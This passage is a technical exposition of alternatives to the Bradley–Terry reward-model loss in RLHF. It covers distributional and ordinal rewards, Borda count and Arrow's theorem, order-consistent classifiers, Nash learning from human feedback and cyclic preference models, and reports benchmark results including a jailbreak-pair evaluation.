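Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(σ_a² + σ_b²))

This is Thurstone's Case III, with a network computing the scores and dispersions. In another version, the network assigns probabilities to ten possible scores. A wide distribution indicates that people judge the answer differently.

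The researchers tested the method on a data set from the AI company Anthropic, in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward model's training data didn't include which instruction each rater had followed. The researchers then gave the model 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained a safe answer and a harmful one.

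| Reward model | Training labels | Scores the harmful answer higher | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible scores, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
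| Ten possible scores, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking answers by the mean of the distribution did worse on jailbreaks than using a single score. Ranking by the 1st percentile, which penalises answers that score very badly under one of the instructions, did better. With ten possible scores, it reduced the number of harmful answers ranked higher from 47 to 25 out of 187, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 percentage points.

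The method also detected the mixture of instructions. In the version with a mean and spread, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

In the original data, you could usually tell from the prompt which instruction applied, so the researchers strengthened the conflict by having GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons under the opposite instruction. They tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them, so the results don't show how much safer a chatbot's answers would be.

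### Separate scores for raters or groups

A wide distribution of scores shows that raters disagree about an answer, but not which raters like it. A model could give each rater a separate set of scores, as Bayesian personalised ranking does for customers. This requires data that identify the raters and include enough comparisons from each one. A new user has made no comparisons, so developers would have to collect some or estimate the user's scores from other information.

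The experiment with Anthropic's data gives some idea of what separate scores preserve. The model trained only on helpfulness labels picked the more helpful answer 72.6% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the combined model, and the model trained only on harmlessness labels almost always preferred the safe answer. But the researchers could separate the labels because they knew which of two instructions the raters had followed, and when raters disagree because their values differ, the data doesn't show which group each rater belongs to.

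Anonymous pairwise comparisons can't reveal such groups. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it also would if half the raters ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, or if everyone answered at random. Complete rankings distinguish these cases, because the middle answer is always B in the first population and always A in the second.

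The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a general result of this kind: identifying the types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers. Several pairwise choices would also work if the rater was consistent and the data recorded that the choices came from the same person. The InstructGPT contractors gave full rankings, but splitting them into pairs discarded this information.

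Raheja and Pochhi also mention a version of DPO that models raters as a mixture of groups. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which group each rater belongs to and fitting a model to each group. Someone still has to choose the number of groups and decide which group's model should answer a given user.

### The case for a single score

Even if developers fit a separate score for each person, their chatbot needs a default for answering users it knows nothing about. Choosing that default means weighing different people's preferences. Separate scores only postpone this decision and make it easier to see.

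The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while satisfying three conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, it must not let one person dictate the result, and the collective order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Borda count and Copeland's rule both violate the last condition. Under Borda count, for example, option C changed the order of A and B. If a reward model violates an axiom, that is therefore a reason to prefer another rule only if the other rule's violations matter less.

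Borda count also has advantages. It accounts for the size of each majority and tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable. It also gives little weight to extreme preferences. This harmed the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that it can also keep a small group with extreme views from dominating the result.

A single reward score can still favor different answers for different users, because it depends on the prompt as well as the answer. If a student mentions a low family income, the reward model can score information about the Pell Grant highly, as long as raters judged answers to such prompts with that student in mind. This only works for differences that users reveal in the prompt. For other differences, a single score is easiest to defend when raters disagree mostly by chance, and hardest when a minority has much more at stake than the majority.

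## Testing alternatives to the Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry model is wrong about many groups of raters, but training with its loss has clearly improved language models. RankNet's loss was also useful for sorting web pages, even though the model behind it was false. Critics who want to replace the Bradley–Terry loss need an alternative that produces better reward models or, preferably, better language models.

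### Learning from one comparison per answer

Sun and colleagues begin by asking why reward models work, even on new answers, when they are trained on so few comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each of 80,000 answers would take on the order of 900,000 comparisons, but the data for a typical reward model would contain only 40,000.

Their explanation is that answers with similar embeddings share evidence, as described earlier. They prove that as comparisons accumulate, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones and the score gaps approach the true gaps. The proof has several conditions:

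- Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, so answers with nearly the same embedding have nearly the same reward.
- Pairs with an almost certain outcome are rare.
- The network grows with the data at a suitable rate, and training comes close to the lowest possible loss.

The theorem explains how sharing can work, but not why 40,000 comparisons are enough. With typical values for the smoothness conditions, the error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of comparisons and d is the length of the embedding. Halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons if d is 10, and 2^501 times as many if d is 2,000, which is realistic for a language model. Real rewards presumably depend on far fewer directions in the embedding than the theorem allows for.

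An error in the predicted probability changes the estimated score gap more when the outcome is nearly certain. Near an even split, an error of 0.01 changes the gap by 0.04, but predicting 0.99 instead of 0.98 changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers of fairly similar quality if the aim is to estimate gaps.

### Order consistency

The theorem assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is true, so it can't show whether the loss is necessary. Sun and colleagues argue that it isn't, because to find the best answer, a reward model only has to give the higher score to whichever of two answers is truly better. They call this property order consistency.

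The only assumption is that raters choose the better answer at least half the time, and more often when the true difference is larger. Under this assumption, no ranking agrees with the labels more often, on average, than the true ranking. A method that predicts the labels well should therefore recover the true order, whatever its loss function.

Their formal guarantee is weaker than this argument. For example, if a model matches 99.75% of the labels and the raters are right at least 97.3% of the time on every pair, the guarantee is only that the model orders at least 75% of pairs correctly. Adding the two error rates gives a stronger guarantee of about 97%. Real raters, such as the InstructGPT contractors, are also much noisier than this example assumes.

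Sun and colleagues propose an alternative that splits each comparison into two separate examples, the answer that won and the answer that lost. Given only one of the two answers, an ordinary classifier learns to predict whether that answer won. The log-odds of that prediction serve as the reward.

The classifier thus estimates an answer's chance of beating a random opponent, which is its normalized Borda count. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is true, with half the opponents scoring 0 and the other half scoring 2.

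| Bradley–Terry score | Chance of beating a random opponent | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 84% | 1.67 |
| 5 | 97% | 3.58 |

The order is the same, but the gaps are different. The classifier also doesn't account for the strength of the opponent, so a win over a poor answer counts as much as a win over a good one. Zermelo had introduced his model to correct for this. The effect averages out if all answers face opponents from the same pool, but not if some face much stronger opponents than others.

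One advantage of the classification approach is that it can use any standard classifier, including boosted trees. Sun and colleagues treated neural networks as the only workable choice for the Bradley–Terry loss, although LambdaMART had long fitted boosted trees to gradients computed from pairwise comparisons.

### More than 12,000 runs with simulated raters

Sun and colleagues compared three reward models: a small neural network with the Bradley–Terry loss, the same kind of network trained as a classifier, and a classifier made of boosted trees. All three used fixed embeddings from a language model with 2 billion parameters. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the answers from three language models, each with and without extra training on examples written by GPT-4. The researchers varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000 and the share of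 wrong labels from 5% to 38%. They also used three ways of choosing pairs and five random seeds, for a total of more than 12,000 runs.

A published reward model supplied the labels and the "gold" scores used to measure quality. For each test prompt, the researchers took the answer that the fitted reward model scored highest out of 500 and measured how much this choice raised the gold score.

The classifiers generally did better than models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Their performance fell less as the labels became noisier, and at the default noise level they did better for every amount of data tested.

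In every run, the simulated raters chose between two answers with log-odds proportional to the difference in gold score, exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The Bradley–Terry loss still often did worse. Sun and colleagues suggest that estimating accurate probabilities, which is the aim of that loss, may be harder than getting the order right. The experiment doesn't test the case that concerns critics most, in which raters don't follow the model. It also used fixed embeddings and untuned default settings, so a full-sized reward model might behave differently.

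In other runs, the simulated rater compared answers to different prompts. Two answers by one language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so raters often pick the worse one. Suppose the rewards for each prompt follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and raters pick the better answer with probability σ(gap). Then 67.5% of the labels are correct. If the average reward also varies between prompts with a variance of 1, comparing across prompts raises this to 72.5%.

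Comparing answers across prompts produced substantially better reward models. The gain was largest when the two answers to each prompt were chosen to be similar. With such pairs, the reward model often learned almost nothing from ordinary comparisons. When the researchers paired the best of ten answers with the worst, comparing across prompts helped little but did no clear harm.

Comparisons between answers to different prompts would also put the scores for those prompts on a common scale, which comparisons within a prompt don't do. But a person would have to decide whether a recipe is better than an explanation of a tax rule, while a simulated rater only has to compare two numbers. The gold scores may not be comparable across prompts if the gold model was also trained only on comparisons within prompts. The reported gain still holds when measured by the gold scores, because the test ranked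 only answers to the same prompt.

### Where the order is not enough

Sun and colleagues tested only the selection of finished answers, because reinforcement learning would have required training a separate language model for every setup. The order of the scores is enough for selection, as they claim, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores. In the table above, two answers with Bradley–Terry scores of 1 and 3 have classifier scores of 0 and 1.67. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry gap multiplies the odds of the better answer by 7.4, and the classifier gap multiplies them by 5.3. The experiments don't show which scores would produce the better policy.

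Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a policy with a higher average Bradley–Terry score can still lose most comparisons, even when the scores are true. Suppose three answers score 0, 3 and 10. A policy that writes the best answer 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time averages 4. A policy that always writes the middle answer averages only 3, but raters would prefer its answer to the first policy's 57% of the time. This conflict arises only when something, such as the penalty for drift, restricts the policy, because an unrestricted policy would always write the best answer.

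### A preference function and its equilibrium

Munos and colleagues drop the scores. Their preference model takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability that a random person prefers the first. They suggest starting with a language model that already judges which of two answers is better, then training it on human comparisons. The prediction for A against C doesn't have to follow from those for A against B and B against C, so the model can represent cycles.

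Without scores, "best" needs a new definition. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

π* = the policy π that maximises min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, because neither side can do better by switching. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it a von Neumann winner and credits Wang and others with studying this aim first.

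In an example from Munos and colleagues, 30% of people prefer B to A, 35% prefer A to C, and 35% prefer C to B, with each group choosing at random between the other pairs. B therefore beats A in 65% of comparisons, while A beats C and C beats B in 67.5% each. The equilibrium policy produces A and B 35% of the time each and C 30% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a slightly higher score than the others, so a policy that only maximises the score always produces A. Even with a penalty of β = 0.02 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy produces A 82% of the time.

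Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of preferences, and that it changes gradually as groups grow or shrink. This holds when preferences form a cycle, but not for disagreement in general. If 51% of people prefer A to B and 49% prefer B, the equilibrium policy without a penalty always writes A, so the minority never gets the response it prefers. The equilibrium follows majorities, whereas Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda count. In the earlier example, where A beat both rivals but B got the highest score, the equilibrium policy would always write A, even though 40% of raters ranked it last.

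They also claim that a preference model depends less on which answers people compared. In the earlier example, adding option C changed the order of the Bradley–Terry scores of A and B, but a preference model with unlimited data would predict the same 60% for A over B with or without C. With limited data, its predictions for unfamiliar pairs would still be guesses.

Finding the equilibrium requires some care. A policy that only learned to beat its current self could chase a cycle forever, from A to B to C and back to A. In the method called Nash-MD, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy π and the starting model π₀:

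opponent(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−m) π₀(y)^m

If π writes A 80% of the time, π₀ writes it 50% of the time, and m is ½, the opponent writes A 67% of the time. The policy's reward for an answer is its predicted chance of beating the opponent's answer. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* explains, the policy plays against itself when m is 0 and against the starting model when m is 1. Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium of a version of the game with a penalty for drift, but their proof requires every answer to have its own adjustable probability, which isn't the case in real language models.

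Burges and colleagues rejected networks that take two pages as input because they required too much computation, and networks that take two answers as input have the same problem. The order of the two answers can also change the network's prediction.

### Rock-paper-scissors with two numbers per answer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, found a way to represent cycles with only one run per answer. Their network gives each answer a short list of numbers instead of a single score. With two numbers, a and b, the log-odds that answer i beats answer j are

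a_i b_j − b_i a_j

Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the expression, so the probabilities for the two orders add up to 1, and an answer has an even chance against itself. If b equals 1 for every answer, the expression becomes a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a as the score.

If b can vary, each answer is a point on a plane. An answer beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, as seen from the origin. Three answers spaced equally around a circle centred on the origin therefore form a cycle, in which each beats the next one anticlockwise.

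| Answer | a | b | Beats | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0 | B | 0.69 | 2/3 |
| B | −0.45 | 0.77 | C | 0.69 | 2/3 |
| C | −0.45 | −0.77 | A | 0.69 | 2/3 |

These numbers reproduce the cycle among three raters described earlier, for which the Bradley–Terry model predicted an even split on every pair. Longer lists give one such expression for each pair of numbers. These expressions are added together, and the network can weight the pairs differently for each prompt. Long enough lists can reproduce any pattern of log-odds.

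Zhang and colleagues report that their model was nearly perfectly accurate on artificial data containing cycles, while the Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. They also report that their model was consistently more accurate than the Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

### Separating the score from the cycle

A model that gives each answer two numbers cannot represent a cycle of three answers together with a fourth that beats them all. The two numbers place each answer at a point on a plane, and an answer beats only the points less than half a turn from it in one direction around the origin. The three points of a cycle spread over more than half a turn, so no fourth point can beat them all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that longer lists of numbers can represent some such patterns, but that for any fixed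 length, there is a cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by a single answer.

Their remedy is to add an ordinary score to the cyclic part:

log-odds = (r_i − r_j) + cyclic part

Suppose A, B and C form the cycle above with equal scores, and D's score is higher by 3. If D's point is no further from the origin than theirs, the cyclic part can change the log-odds by at most 0.8, so D beats each of them at least 90% of the time.

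The design follows from a theorem that any such table of log-odds splits into a part that comes from scores and a purely cyclic part. An answer's score is its average log-odds against all answers, and the cyclic part averages to zero for every answer. The trained network does not separate the two parts cleanly. The cyclic lists should average to zero, but in one model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), which is large for vectors of length 1. The supposedly cyclic part therefore probably also contained some ordinary ranking.

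Huang and colleagues trained all the versions on the same set of about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four answers.

| Preference model | Accuracy, Gemma with 2 billion parameters | Accuracy, Llama with 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Two numbers | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| Four numbers | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Score plus two numbers | 57.6% | 71.0% |
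| Score plus four numbers | 57.1% | 70.7% |

In this test, lists of numbers without a score had no reliable advantage over Bradley–Terry. The combined model gained 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. Changing secondary details, such as whether to fix the length of the lists, moved its average by −1.1 to +0.6 points, so the gain is not much larger than the effect of such choices. Huang and colleagues emphasise its lead over Bradley–Terry on questions with several equally correct answers. The percentages fit a set of 102 questions, which makes that lead one question for the larger model and two for the smaller.

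The benefit is clearer on their artificial data. Each prompt had three answers that beat one another in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. Accuracy rose first to about 75%, the level a model reaches by recognising the fourth answer and guessing among the other three, and then towards 100%. The combined model reached 75% sooner than the model that used a list of four numbers, and its final accuracy was higher. It can therefore learn cycles, but the earlier experiments on human choices leave doubt about whether real comparisons contain many of them.

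### Ratings from 1 to 9

Other alternatives keep a single scale but model noise differently. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. It needs no new output layer because it uses the probabilities that the language model already assigns to the digits. It resembles the version with ten possible scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues had tested.

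The chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B:

P(A beats B) = Σ_k P(A's rating is k) × P(B's rating is below k)

Suppose a model is equally likely to rate answer A 7 or 8, and equally likely to rate answer B 6 or 7. A wins with probability 0.75, and both get 7 with probability 0.25. If A is the preferred answer, training minimises −log P(A beats B), which raises A's ratings and lowers B's. A tie doesn't count as a win for A, so training also penalises the model for rating the two answers equally.

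This is Thurstone's idea of varying impressions, except that the network learns the shape of each distribution. If the ratings could take any value and each followed a Gumbel distribution of fixed width, the result would be the Bradley–Terry model, for the reason given in the section on Luce. A scale of nine ratings can only approximate this. It also keeps scores finite, since even an answer that never loses can't average more than 9.

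A rating can still have no absolute meaning if the training data record only which answer won. The researchers added labels of good, normal or bad to some answers, and trained the model to rate good answers between 7 and 9 and bad ones between 1 and 3. A simple version of this rule did nothing to raise a good answer's rating from 7 to 9 once the competing answer's rating was in a lower range, so they widened the permitted regions to correct this. On 100 good and 100 bad answers that experts had chosen, the scores mostly fell in the intended ranges.

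*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* claims gains of 2.9 to 7.4 percentage points over earlier reward models, but those models differ in size and training data. In the fairest test, which used the same 32-billion-parameter language model and changed only the loss, the Bradley–Terry loss scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower than the new one across the benchmarks. In a separate test on role play, a plain Bradley–Terry model scored 66.3, a Bradley–Terry loss with a required margin between the scores 67.9, and the new loss 68.1. Adding the quality labels raised the new method to 70.2. In that test, adding a margin to the old loss, a small change, gave most of the new loss's benefit, and the labels added more than the remaining 0.2-point difference between the losses.

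The results also depend on the benchmark. On PPE-Preference, which tests agreement with human preferences, a Bradley–Terry model with 27 billion parameters scored highest in the paper's comparison, at 68.3. The best version of the new method scored 65.3.

### From better accuracy to better policies

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is weak evidence of how well it will work for training a policy, because training moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the test. The main experiments on ratings from 1 to 9 compare only reward models. Huang and colleagues also trained policies, so their evidence is more relevant.

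The method is a form of self-play. In each round, the policy generates several answers to a prompt, and the preference model estimates each answer's average chance of beating the others. Training then makes the policy more likely to generate the answers whose average chance is above 50%.

Each answer therefore still gets a single number, its Borda count against the current policy. Unlike an ordinary reward, this number changes as the policy changes. In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose the policy produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. C then wins 62% of its comparisons, A 50% and B 38%, so training favours C. If C became common enough, B would have the highest count.

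With preference models built on the smaller Gemma model, the policies' win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, were 40.9% for Bradley–Terry and 42.1% for lists of numbers. The combined model reached 46.8%, but Huang and colleagues also changed the training algorithm for that result. The new algorithm gives extra weight to the ordinary scores at first and gradually restores the cyclic part. With their settings, the ordinary scores count double in the first round and the cyclic part has a weight of 0, which rises to 0.29 in the second round and 0.42 in the third. Cycles therefore contributed little to their best policy after three rounds, and the larger score gaps in the early rounds may explain some of its advantage.

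On AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects win rates for answer length, the combined model reached 43.0% with the ordinary algorithm and 44.75% with the new one. In a test with a larger policy, the win rate rose from 38.4% before training to 48.8% with Bradley–Terry and 52.2% with the combined model and the new algorithm. Bradley–Terry alone therefore achieved most of the improvement. GPT models judged all these comparisons, but the researchers checked their judgments against people's.

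Giving up scores also makes it harder to choose among finished answers. If the preferences form a cycle, no answer beats all the others, and a developer needs another rule to pick one. An obvious rule is to choose the answer with the highest average chance of winning, but this brings back the Borda count, whose result depends on which other answers are present. A developer also can't plot progress as a single average reward, since a policy's win rate depends on its opponent. Huang and colleagues' model keeps an ordinary score for such purposes, but that score leaves out whatever the cyclic part has learned.

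One could first test whether a data set needs a more flexible model. Fang and colleagues mention statistical tests for strong stochastic transitivity, a condition that every model with one score per item satisfies. But in typical reward-model data, each answer appears in only one comparison, so the data can't directly show a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A network that predicts such a cycle is relying on similarities between different answers.
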